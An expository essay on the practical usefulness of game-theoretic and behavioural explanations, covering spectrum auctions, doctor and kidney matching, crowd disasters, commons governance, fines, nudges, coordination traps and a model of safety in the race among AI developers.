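Ariel Rubinstein, a game theorist, doubts that game theory should be used to give advice. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein, 1991), he describes it as an abstract study of the concepts people use when they reason about conflict and cooperation, and says it is not meant to predict behaviour. On this view, experiments in which people depart from equilibrium do not count against the theory, but nobody has a reason to follow it either.

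Rubinstein told Sophie Roell, in *The best books on Game Theory*, that he had never seen a game theorist give theory-based advice more useful than a layman's. He compares models to fables, which can help people see a situation differently but not decide what to do tomorrow. He accepts that some game theorists give good advice, but attributes it to their personal abilities. Game theorists forecast poorly in Green's study of real conflicts, which fits Rubinstein's view, although Green tested forecasts, not advice.

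Roger Myerson, another game theorist, defends a more practical role for the field. Suppose a government changes a sealed-bid auction from first-price, where the winner pays his own bid, to second-price, where he pays the second-highest bid. In *Value of Game Theory*, Myerson points out that a theory based on habitual responses to what people perceive would not help much in predicting the effect, because a bidder still sits at the same typewriter and fills in almost the same form. To see why his bid might change, we have to consider what he wants and how the new rule affects his chances of getting it.

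Suppose a licence is worth 100 to a bidder. In the first-price auction, he must bid below 100 to gain anything, and how far below depends on what he expects others to bid. In the second-price auction, he should bid exactly 100 whatever the others do. Bidding less can only lose him a licence he could have had for under 100, and bidding more can only make him pay more than it is worth. The second-price auction therefore removes the main difficulty in advising him, which is forecasting his rivals' bids. Auction designers can sometimes choose rules for this reason.

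### Selling the airwaves

The best-known example of such design is the sale of radio licences by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Alexandrova and Northcott tell its history in *Progress in Economics*. Earlier auctions in other countries had gone badly. New Zealand held second-price auctions without a minimum price, and a student who bid $5 for a small-town television station's licence won it and paid nothing, because nobody else had bid. Second-price rules make bidding simple but don't guarantee the seller any income.

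Between 1994 and 1996, the FCC held seven auctions that raised $20 billion, more than the government or the industry had expected. It sold many licences at once, over many rounds, and showed bidders each other's bids after every round. Bidders who were not active enough lost part of their right to bid later. Economic theorists had argued for this new format, and some of them, along with much of the press, called the result a triumph for game theory.

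Game theory predicted two opposing effects of open bidding on prices, which the auction's designers needed to consider. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the winner is often whoever has overestimated that value most. Open bidding should reduce the fear of this "winner's curse", because bidders can learn from each other's bids, and so it should raise prices. But it also makes collusion easier, which lowers them. The FCC couldn't tell from theory which effect would be larger, and no model covered the whole auction.

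Experiments filled some of these gaps. Charles Plott and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology found that bidders sometimes stayed in an auction just to make a rival pay more. They did this more when they knew who was still bidding, which they could work out in a shared room from the sound of key clicks. Each rule's effect also depended on the other rules and the software, so the team had to test them together. Students first bid using the FCC's own program. The researchers then hired them to look for ways to derail the auction, and used a second program to check the FCC program's calculations.

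Plott's team also helped during the first real auction. Their experiments had shown that the time between rounds made little difference to efficiency, so the FCC could safely change it. According to the philosopher Francesco Guala, nobody could observe what the licences were worth to the companies, so the team compared price movements with those in laboratory auctions they knew to be efficient. The prices moved in much the same way, which the team took as a sign that the real auction was working.

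Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that the models served as "open formulas", such as "open auctions defeat the winner's curse under conditions ...". The sentence comes from the model, and experiments have to fill in the conditions. This supports Rubinstein's doubts about the newspapers' version of the story, but not his stronger claim that game theory cannot be useful in practice. Because the designers knew which sentences to complete, they didn't have to test rules at random.

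High revenue also doesn't prove that the licences went to the right companies. There was little resale afterwards, which is a good sign, but *Measuring the Efficiency of an FCC Spectrum Auction* (Fox and Bajari, 2013) estimates that selling four large regional licences would have made one of these auctions 48 percent more efficient. The largest winner in that auction, NextWave, later went bankrupt owing most of what it had bid.

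### Doctors and kidneys

American hospitals once competed for medical students by making offers ever earlier, in some cases two years before graduation. In the early 1950s, the medical profession set up a central clearinghouse to which students and hospitals sent rankings of each other. Its organisers, who had no game theory to guide them, replaced their first procedure after students objected to it, and the second one lasted for decades.

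David Gale and Lloyd Shapley supplied the theory in 1962. They called a matching stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. In their procedure, deferred acceptance, each doctor starts by applying to her first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. A hospital can drop an applicant it has kept if one it prefers applies later. The process ends when no doctor has applications left to make.

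Suppose Dana applies to City Hospital, which rejects her, and then to Lake Hospital, which has already given its only place provisionally to Finn. If Lake prefers Dana, it drops Finn and takes her, so she has lost nothing by trying City first. When doctors make the applications and each applies only for herself, no doctor can do better than by submitting her true ranking, whatever the others submit.

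Alvin Roth showed in 1984 that the doctors' clearinghouse had been using a procedure equivalent to deferred acceptance, with hospitals making the offers. Theory thus explained the success of a procedure that people had already developed by trial and error. Roth later compared clearinghouses in different regions of Britain and found that those with stable procedures generally survived, while most of the others failed. Because the regions also differed in other ways, he and John Kagel tested a stable and an unstable procedure in the laboratory. Like British doctors, participants using the stable procedure gradually stopped making early deals outside it.

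In the 1990s, Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned the American clearinghouse so that applicants made the offers. Their main difficulty was couples who wanted jobs in the same city. Theorists had shown that there may be no stable matching when couples take part, but they didn't know how often this would happen. Roth and Peranson ran their program on the rankings from earlier years and found a stable matching each time. They also found that only about one applicant in a thousand would have got a different job under the new procedure.

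Suppose a woman with blood type A wants to give a kidney to her husband, who has type B, and another couple has the opposite problem. Neither donor can help their own spouse, but each can help the other's. Doctors had proposed and carried out such kidney exchanges before economists became involved. In 2004, Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver published a method for organising them on a large scale, adapted from an earlier model of people trading houses.

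The economists' first design allowed kidney exchanges among many couples at once. Surgeons objected that all the operations had to take place at the same time, because a donor whose spouse had already received a kidney could otherwise back out, and no contract could legally bind them to donate. Even an exchange between two couples needs four operating theatres. The economists reworked the theory for exchanges between two couples, and later showed that allowing exchanges among three couples would capture most of the remaining gains.

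The surgeon Michael Rees found a way around the limit in 2007. He started a chain with a donor who wanted to give a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's spouse then gave one to a patient in another couple, and so on. Each couple received a kidney before giving one, so if a donor dropped out, the next couple still had a kidney to trade. The operations could therefore take place months apart. This first chain led to ten transplants.

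### Playing by somebody else's rules

The best counterexample to Rubinstein's remark about laymen is the advice that Bulow, Levin and Milgrom gave a bidder in the FCC's 2006 spectrum auction, described in their paper *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions* (2009). The FCC offered 1,122 licences, and the winning bids came to $13.9 billion. The bidder, a group of cable television companies called SpectrumCo, wanted to cover the whole country but risked spending billions on some regions and then finding the others too expensive.

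SpectrumCo's advisers forecast prices from the bidders' budgets. Each round, they added up what all the bidders would have to pay if their current bids won. As prices rise, companies reach their budgets, and this total levels off near what the auction will finally raise. In the 2006 auction, it peaked at $14.2 billion after only 12 of 161 rounds. Bids on the large regional licences already took up so much of this money that little would be left for the smaller licences, so SpectrumCo switched to the smaller ones. It paid $0.45 per megahertz per person covered, while the four largest established companies paid an average of $0.68. At their prices, SpectrumCo would have paid over a billion dollars more.

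Rubinstein could credit the advisers' personal cleverness for the result, and they admit that luck played a part. They are also reporting on their own work in a single auction. But their rivals had the same information about bids, and the method has some support beyond this case. In ten large auctions, when the total of all bids reached 90 percent of the final revenue, the winning bids at that point stood at between 16 and 82 percent of it. As Kadane and Larkey recommended, the advice started from a forecast of the other bidders' spending and did not require those bidders to play an equilibrium.

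SpectrumCo had also doubled the prices of the most valuable licences with sudden high bids, to find out early whether it could afford them. A competing group of satellite companies then left the auction. The FCC later restricted such bids, so another bidder couldn't simply copy the strategy. Unlike the FCC, which could correct its rules for the next auction, SpectrumCo had only one chance to get its forecast right.

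Designers can also choose rules that make forecasting less important. A doctor who submits her true ranking doesn't need to know what other doctors will do, whereas SpectrumCo had to know how much its rivals would spend. Some people misunderstand even simple rules. In a clearinghouse for graduate psychology programmes in Israel, some applicants ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one, which could only hurt them. The clearinghouse can still work if most applicants give their true rankings, and its organisers can explain the rules better the following year.

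Designers don't control everything people can do outside their rules. Some hospitals arrange kidney exchanges among their own easily matched patient-donor pairs and send only the difficult pairs to the shared programme. The easy pairs could have helped more patients in the shared programme. Economists have proposed giving hospitals credit for each easy pair they submit, which they could use to get kidneys for their difficult cases.

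## How the explanation changes the policy

Auction designers, police chiefs and day-care managers all rely on explanations of how people respond to rules. A useful explanation has to identify something they can change and correctly predict what the change would do. Crowd disasters, shared pastures, fines and nudges are good tests of this, because people have explained each in several ways and acted on the explanations.

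### Deaths in crowds

Newspapers often blame panic for deaths in crowds. On this view, fear spreads until people stop thinking and trample each other, so the authorities should withhold alarming news, broadcast calming messages and hold people back with barriers.

This advice has a poor record. Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime (1991) compared ways of evacuating an underground station in Newcastle. Passengers who heard only an alarm bell were slow to leave, and people left fastest when announcements told them what was happening and where to go. Barriers can do harm. English football clubs in the 1980s kept supporters in pens behind high fences, because the authorities saw them mainly as a threat to order. At Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield in 1989, police opened a gate and a crowd walked into pens that were already full. The fences kept people in, and 97 died. Some officers at first mistook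 people climbing out for hooligans invading the pitch.

According to *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, crowds in emergencies rarely over-react, and people in them often support each other. The psychologist John Drury and his colleagues explain this by shared identity. *Are we in this together?* describes their model, in which a common threat leads strangers to see themselves as one group. Researchers have found this among survivors of terrorist attacks, floods and fires. *The impact of security countermeasures on human behavior during active shooter incidents* reports that participants in virtual evacuations run by Drury's team cooperated more when they learned that the people around them went to the same university or supported the same football club.

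Survivors may remember their own conduct too kindly, so experiments with something at stake provide useful evidence. In *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma* (Moussaïd and Trauernicht, 2016), players under time and financial pressure decided how much risk to take to help others. They took as much risk in emergencies as in normal conditions. Most kept helping until their own chance of success was no better than the group's. But they reached fewer people when time was short, and players who had started out selfish became more so.

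Alexander Mintz, another psychologist, argued in 1951 that pushing at an exit can be a sensible response to what others are doing. He gathered groups around a large bottle, and each person held a string tied to a metal cone inside it. Only one cone could pass through the neck at a time, and water was rising from the bottom. When Mintz paid people for dry cones and fined them for wet ones, more than half of the groups jammed the neck. When he presented the task as a test of cooperation, with no money at stake, no group jammed it badly, even when his assistants shouted to create excitement.

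Mintz's paid groups faced much the same problem as Ana and Ben. Taking turns is best if everyone else takes turns, but once a few people push, those who wait get wet. This explanation supports adding exits and organising queues that people can trust. It can't be used to work out how much harm pushing does, because that depends on the exit. In the 1990s, Helen Muir and her colleagues evacuated volunteers from a stationary aircraft and sometimes paid a bonus to the first half to get out. Competing for the bonus sped up the evacuation when the passage was wide, but slowed it down when the passage was narrower than about 70 centimetres.

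In a very dense crowd, people may have almost no choices left to make. In 2000, Dirk Helbing, Illés Farkas and Tamás Vicsek described each person as a body subject to forces:

m dv/dt = m(v⁰ − v)/τ + forces from other people + forces from walls

Here m is the person's mass, v their velocity, v⁰ the velocity they want and τ the time they take to adjust. With the values in the model, an 80-kilogram person who wants to walk at 1.5 metres per second but can't move pushes forward with a force of 80 × 1.5/0.5 = 240 newtons. Wanting to go twice as fast doubles the push. In simulations of a room with a narrow door, people got out more slowly once they wanted to walk faster than about 1.5 metres per second, because their bodies wedged together at the door.

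Helbing and his colleagues called this "escape panic", and *Understanding Social-Force Model in Psychological Principles of Collective Behavior* (2016) interprets the gap between v⁰ and v as stress. But the push is the same if people are merely eager to see a band. *Emergent Structural Mechanisms for High-Density Collective Motion Inspired by Human Crowds* (Bottinelli, Sumpter and Silverberg, 2016) removes social interaction from a similar model and keeps little more than physical contact and a place everyone wants to reach.

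Gu, Guiselin and colleagues made no assumptions about behaviour in *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025). In four different years they filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, where more than 5,000 people fill a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide. Once the density passed about four people per square metre, groups of hundreds began to move together in orbits that took about 18 seconds. Nobody gave a signal, and the orbits ran clockwise as often as anticlockwise. When a security team split the crowd in two, the halves orbited faster, which suggests that the period depends on the space available. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) produces similar orbits, with a period of about 12 seconds, by simulating people who lose their balance faster than they regain it.

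Gu and his colleagues found the same motion in recordings of the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, where 21 people died. The density there had reached about eight people per square metre. Scimex, a science news service, still called the Duisburg crowd "panicked" in its notice about the research, although the physical explanation doesn't require panic.

A group moving this way can weigh more than ten tonnes, so its members can't stop it by staying calm. However, organisers could detect the orbits on ordinary video while people are still moving by less than a body's width. In Pamplona the motion began about half an hour before the density peaked, which might be enough time to act. Gu and colleagues propose this monitoring, but organisers would still have to show that they can respond to the warning in time.

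Limiting entry is a more familiar way to act on the physical explanation. Suppose a ramp of 500 square metres holds 500 people, and 100 arrive every minute while 60 leave. The crowd grows by 40 a minute and reaches a density of four people per square metre after about 38 minutes. If stewards then admit only 50 a minute, the crowd shrinks by 10 a minute, whatever the people on the ramp believe.

High density does not always cause a disaster. Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* calls San Fermín in Pamplona a "happy counterexample" to the Love Parade, and a strict limit of four people per square metre would end the festival's opening in its present form. A limit also has to cover the whole route. After more than 340 pilgrims died at the Jamarat Bridge near Mecca in 2006, the Saudi authorities rebuilt the bridge on several levels, separated the flows and gave groups of pilgrims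 set times. The new bridge has worked well, but in 2015 at least 769 people, and probably many more, died where two streets leading to it met.

The best remedy therefore depends on how dense the crowd is. Entry limits work before people lose control of their movements. Ordered exits help while people can still decide whether to push. A calming message helps if the danger is imaginary, but people in real danger need to know where to go. The evidence of cooperation gives organisers a reason to tell them. It also gives organisers a reason to explain the wait to people at the back, who can't feel the pressure at the front.

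### Pastures and fisheries

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders share it, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 30 worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, or 3, so he gains 7 while the group loses 20. Each herder therefore adds cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought the remedy was either to divide the pasture into private property or to have the state restrict its use. Others restated the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma and drew the same conclusion.

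The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used game theory to show how much one must assume to reach this conclusion. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), two herders each get 10 if both restrain themselves and 0 if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he gets 11 and the other loses 1. Ostrom then added officials who fine overgrazers 2. The table gives a herder's average payoff when the other herder restrains himself.

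| | Restraint | Overgrazing |
|---|---|---|
| **No officials** | 10 | 11 |
| **Officials who are always right** | 10 | 9 |
| **Officials who are right 70 percent of the time** | 9.4 | 9.6 |

In the grazing example, state control works only if officials are right more than 75 percent of the time. If they are right 70 percent of the time, they miss 30 percent of overgrazers and fine 30 percent of innocent herders, so herders again profit more by overgrazing. Dividing the meadow into two private plots may also fail if rain falls on one half this year and the other half next year, whereas one shared pasture would have fed both herds.

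Ostrom added a third possibility, in which the herders agree on a limit themselves and share the cost of enforcing it. They know the pasture better than a distant official does, and each has a reason to watch the other.

She found many communities that had done something like this. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed people to send only as many cows to the alpine pasture as they could feed over the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half of the fine. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. A fisher who found somebody else at a good spot on his day would object at once, so enforcement took very little effort.

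The places where such arrangements had lasted shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource and where its boundaries lay, and the rules suited local conditions. Most users could help change the rules, and monitors were users or answered to them. Penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders. Users had cheap ways to settle disputes, and governments left them free to organise. Large systems were made up of smaller ones. Ostrom called these features design principles, although few of the communities had designed their arrangements all at once.

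Because Ostrom began by studying arrangements that had survived, she risked mistaking local customs for causes of success. But she also studied failures, and a 2010 review by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás found that 91 later studies mostly supported her design principles. Laboratory experiments give better evidence about cause and effect. When Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) let groups discuss a shared resource and choose their own system of fines, the groups achieved about 90 percent of the possible gains. Groups that could fine each other but not talk did much worse, partly because they spent their gains on punishment.

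Satellite images of Inner Asia allow a rough comparison of the policies. Ostrom and four colleagues reported in 1999 that about a tenth of the pasture in the Mongolian area was degraded, compared with more than a third in the Chinese area and about three quarters in the Russian one. Mongolia had let herders keep moving their animals between shared pastures, while the other two states had settled theirs in collectives, and China had later moved towards private plots. The areas also differed in other ways, so ownership may not explain the whole gap.

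Hardin's explanation remains a good guide where many strangers can take as much as they like. Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham (2008) studied more than 11,000 fisheries and found that those with tradable catch quotas had collapsed about half as often as the others. A quota gives each owner a lasting share of the stock, which is close to the private property Hardin proposed. Ostrom objected to recommending state control or private property without first asking whether users already had rules. A government that imposes either one without asking may abolish an arrangement that works. For example, it may nationalise a forest that villagers had been guarding and then be unable to afford guards.

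### The price of being late

Day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late and a teacher had to stay with their children. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals at ten centres for 20 weeks. In the fifth week, six randomly selected centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child picked up more than ten minutes late. A babysitter would have charged that much for 30 to 40 minutes. The centres cancelled the fine after twelve weeks without explanation.

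| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres with no fine** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The usual theory of deterrence predicts that a penalty will make the penalised behaviour less common if nothing else changes. Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine changed how parents saw the situation, and they offer two main explanations.

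One explanation is strategic. Parents signed a contract that set a closing time but no penalty for missing it. Suppose coming late is worth 15 shekels to a father. He thinks each late arrival carries a 1 percent chance that the centre will expel his child, which would cost him 3,000. The expected cost of coming late is therefore 30, so he comes on time. When the centre announces a fine of 10, he concludes that it won't do anything worse, and he starts coming late. After the centre cancels the fine, he still believes that it won't expel anyone, so he has even less reason to come on time.

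The other explanation is about norms. Parents may at first have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, then come to see it as a service with a price. This explanation needs a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to account for why parents kept coming late after the fine ended. The researchers admit that needing three norms to explain three facts "may not look optimal", and that their data can't decide between the explanations.

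The two explanations lead to different advice. If parents had learned that the centre was lenient, it should announce a serious penalty, such as expulsion for repeated lateness. If the fine had replaced a sense of obligation, the centre should remind parents that a teacher is waiting to go home. A large enough fine would work under either explanation, as Gneezy and Rustichini point out.

The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine did all of these things. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that the town consulted parents, explained how lateness affected the staff, and introduced a fine that rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. As a last resort, it could exclude the child. Late arrivals at its 32 centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

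Another town could usefully copy the whole package, but the result doesn't show which explanation is right, because the French town changed several things at once and there was no control group. Parents there were also late for only about 0.6 percent of pickups to begin with, compared with nearly 5 percent in the Haifa centres that later introduced the fine, so the French norm of punctuality may already have been stronger.

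Rubinstein, the game theorist who compared models to fables, criticised the Haifa study. In remarks that Econlib reproduced in 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he had not been allowed to speak to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment with managers who agreed to take Rubinstein's calls, and found the same pattern. This time they also had records for individual families, and lateness increased most among those that had often been late before the fine. A manager might therefore do better to speak to those families than to make a rule for everybody.

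That was a second study by the same researchers, and independent evidence is mixed. In an online survey about an imaginary day-care centre, respondents said they would be late less often when there was a fine, and the effect ended when the fine was removed. These answers are weak evidence of what people would do at a real centre, but they give some reason to doubt that fines usually backfire.

Psychologists call it "crowding out" when money replaces other motives. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found that people paid a little for performance did worse than people paid nothing, while larger payments worked better than small ones. In one experiment, students answered 50 questions from an IQ test, and those who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worst. In another, school students collected money for charity. Asulin, Heller and Munichor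 revisited that experiment with 245 pairs of students in *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*. A low payment again reduced the amount collected, and non-monetary incentives increased it.

But crowding out is far from universal. According to IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, early studies often found it, but more recent ones find that incentives for helpful behaviour often succeed. These incentives may, however, draw people away from other good causes. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combines results from experiments with 2,894 farmers, fishers and other people who live from natural resources. Payments increased conservation, and people were no less willing to conserve after the payments ended than before they began.

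Some findings in this literature also conflict with ordinary economic theory. Irsova reports in a meta-analysis that financial incentives have zero or tiny average effects on performance in field experiments, after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, which covers 40 years of research, suggests one reason why averages can mislead. Incentives better predicted how much people did, while interest in the task better predicted how well they did it. A manager therefore needs to know what kind of performance a payment is meant to improve, and should try it in a few places first, as the Haifa researchers did.

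### Small changes and large claims

A nudge changes how people encounter a choice, for example through a clearer letter or a different default, while leaving the options and their prices almost the same. Nudges rest on psychological explanations. If people fail to save because they put off filling in forms, for example, an employer can enrol them in a savings plan automatically and let them opt out. Governments have set up nudge units to design and test such changes.

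*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collects 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, and compares them with trials in academic journals. On average, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged rose by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. Selective publication distorts the published results more when trials are small. Suppose a nudge raises the share of people who claim a benefit from 26 to 27.4 percent, and many researchers test it with 200 people in each group. In a trial of that size, a difference must be at least about 8.6 points to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If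 journals print only significant results, every published success will exaggerate the true 1.4-point effect at least sixfold. With 20,000 people in each group, a difference of 0.9 points is enough, so large trials can detect the true effect.

An increase of 1.4 points can still be worthwhile, since a redesigned letter to a million people would lead 14,000 more of them to act, at hardly any extra cost. The title of The Decision Lab's interview with Linos, *Nudges Work (and practitioners know exactly how well)*, refers to the finding that people who worked in nudge units predicted the average effect almost perfectly, while most other forecasters overestimated it. The practitioners had seen the results of many trials, including unpublished ones.

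A similar dispute followed a 2022 meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and her colleagues. They combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would raise the share of people who act from half to about two thirds. They saw signs of publication bias but thought nudges worked well on the whole. Maximilian Maier and his colleagues reanalysed the data with a stronger correction for this bias and got 0.04, which would raise the share only from 50 to about 52 percent. They found the evidence inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults. For nudges that only provide information or reminders, they found more evidence against an average effect than for one.

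Barnabas Szaszi and others responded that effects vary too much between nudges and settings for the average to be worth arguing about. This is sensible, and it makes the explanation behind each nudge more important. A city that wants more people to claim a benefit has to know whether those who don't claim it overlook the letter, find the form too hard or don't want the benefit, because a brighter envelope helps only in the first case.

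A nudge may change the behaviour it targets without achieving its purpose. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) found that automatic enrolment raised participation in one American company's pension plan from 49 to 86 percent. But James Choi and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that in the long run, automatic enrolment raises saving by only about 0.6 percent of income. Many employees withdraw their money when they change jobs. The psychological explanation was right about why people didn't join, but to save more, they also had to keep the money in the plan.

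Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had both worked on behavioural policy, made a broader criticism in 2022. They distinguished an "i-frame", in which policymakers try to correct individuals' mistakes within an existing system, from an "s-frame", in which they change the system through taxes, laws and institutions. They argued that i-frame policies had produced disappointing results and had drawn attention away from s-frame ones. Companies have an interest in encouraging this focus on individuals. BP, for example, popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which directs attention to consumers' habits rather than the rules for selling fuel.

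Defenders such as Cass Sunstein, who helped to invent nudging, reply that governments can use both approaches and that a cheap policy with a small benefit is still worth adopting. Members of the British nudge unit also point out that they have worked on system-level policies, including a levy on sugary drinks that began in 2018. The levy applies above set sugar thresholds, so manufacturers can avoid it by using less sugar. Between 2015 and early 2019, the share of eligible drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres fell from about half to 15 percent. The policy didn't depend on shoppers reading labels or resisting temptation, though its designers still had to predict correctly how manufacturers would respond.

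In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein tested whether nudges weaken support for stronger measures. They asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax, and fewer chose the tax when they could also make green electricity the default for households. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the default would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax.

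## Incentives or choices in failing institutions and the AI race

The choice Chater and Loewenstein describe, between correcting individuals and changing the system, is hardest when an institution produces results that almost nobody in it wants. A reformer could change the payoffs, replace the people in charge, change their beliefs, or help them build something they don't yet know how to build. Each remedy assumes a different explanation of the failure, and all four have supporters in the dispute over the race to build advanced AI.

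### Traps that nobody chose

In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay about traps that persist although everyone in them would like to escape. He named their cause Moloch, after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In one example, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so no farm earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. An owner who then disconnects his filter earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they soon copy him.

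Alexander saw the same pattern in arms races, sweatshops and scientific publishing. People who sacrifice something valuable for a competitive advantage win, and the rest have to follow or drop out. In the end nobody has an advantage and the valuable thing is gone. He thought spare resources, physical limits and the need to please customers and voters hold this process back for now, but expected technology to weaken all three. That would leave coordination, by which he meant enforced agreements, to hold it back.

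On this account, a reformer should change the payoffs. A fine of $300 a month for running without a filter would be enough, because an owner gains only $299 by disconnecting it. Replacing the owners would achieve nothing, since their successors would face the same choice. Alexander admitted that whoever imposes the fines might become a tyrant, and that officials compete for jobs and status too.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied with a dialogue about another ancient god, Mot, who stands for the lack of technology. Doctors can't cure some diseases because the cures are hard to find, not because a force like Mot is holding them back. Ngo thinks the same is true of coordination. Even if all 1,000 owners want clean water, somebody has to draft a contract, measure the waste, settle disputes and stop the inspectors from taking bribes. He compares the limited liability company, which let people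 work together in a new way, to the steam engine, because both had to be invented. He advises building the capacity to coordinate.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people could "just agree". But even under a well-drafted contract, an owner will disconnect his filter if it pays him to, so its designers need to understand the incentive Alexander described.

The blogger José Luis Ricón objected that people escape many such traps. Alexander had imagined a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys or complains. Everyone hates the rules but obeys because they expect the others to enforce them. Ricón argued that somebody would eventually complain at a family dinner, their relatives wouldn't kill them, and the agreement to stop would spread from one household to the next. Real people care about each other and meet repeatedly.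 In 2013, Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange found that 56 percent of the female prisoners they tested cooperated even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, compared with 37 percent of students.

Ricón also argued that some of Alexander's examples aren't traps. Wasteful subsidies, for example, persist partly because the companies that receive them want them. A reformer of subsidies therefore has to overcome opposition from those companies, whereas a reformer at the lake should look for norms the owners already share, as Ostrom did with herders.

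*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* answers both critics by treating Moloch as a selection process, like the one that removed the high-priced bakeries. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, people who cooperate just earn less, but in Alexander's central examples they disappear. Selection is the single force that Ngo said was missing. In response to Ricón, the essay suggests that today's cooperation may depend on temporary plenty, such as cheap energy from fossil fuels. This suggestion is hard to test because it could explain away any amount of cooperation.

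Selection also explains only the later part of the fish-farm story. An owner who keeps his filter earns $700 minus $1 for each farm without one, so he loses money only once more than 700 farms have disconnected theirs. Until then, owners disconnect their filters because they decide to copy their neighbours, and persuasion might stop them. After that, an owner who keeps his filter will go bankrupt, however much he cares about the environment, unless somebody changes the payoffs.

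### Doctors and enemies

Alexander's 2018 essay *Conflict Vs. Mistake* describes another disagreement about failing institutions. Mistake theorists compare politics to medicine. They think people disagree about what is wrong with the state, and that better evidence and open debate will help. Conflict theorists see politics as a war in which the powerful know what they are doing. They think the institution already works well for the powerful, so the remedy is to organise everyone else and take that power away. Alexander thought mistake theory was probably more useful, but said he had become less sure.

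The two theories lead to opposite advice about punishment, as *conflict vs mistake* explains. Someone who breaks an agreement on purpose will respond to a penalty, but someone who breaks it by accident can't, and may see the penalty as an attack. If a farmer's filter fails and his neighbours disconnect theirs in revenge, they may start a feud that pollutes the lake for years.

Alexander collected replies in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake*. One reader objected that the badly aligned incentives mistake theorists like to discuss are conflicts of interest. Another compared conflict theory to a bad Nash equilibrium, in which no faction compromises because each assumes the others won't. Alexander answered that mistake theorists accept that interests conflict, but instead of trying to win fights, they try to design rules that prevent them, such as religious freedom.

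Designing rules requires both theories. The designer of the lake contract must include penalties because she has to assume that some owners will cheat whenever they gain from it. She must also assume that owners can recognise a better arrangement when she explains it, or she would have no reason to propose one.

Even a rule that helps everybody can favour one side. According to *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games*, people's bargaining positions may determine whether they want to increase the total gains first or agree on the shares first. Suppose the large farms can afford filters and the small ones need help paying for them. If the small farms installed filters at their own expense, they would have nothing left to bargain with, so they have good reason to hold out for a subsidy while the lake gets dirtier. The owner of a large farm who calls holding out a mistake may also be protecting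 his own share.

### How much safety a race leaves

Some people in AI have in effect tried replacing those in charge. OpenAI's founders in 2015 and Anthropic's in 2021 said they wanted powerful AI to be developed safely, and both companies now compete to build the most capable systems. An incentive explanation predicts this, although the founders may also have wanted to build such systems from the start.

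Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the incentive as a game. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. With probability s it succeeds, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, the safety level in equilibrium is

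s = µ/(en)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1, two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. A team that cut this to 0.49 would raise its chance of winning by about 1 percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now carry an extra 1 percent risk of disaster, which costs it 0.005. If both teams were more careful than this, each would gain by cutting corners, and if both were less careful, each would gain by taking more care.

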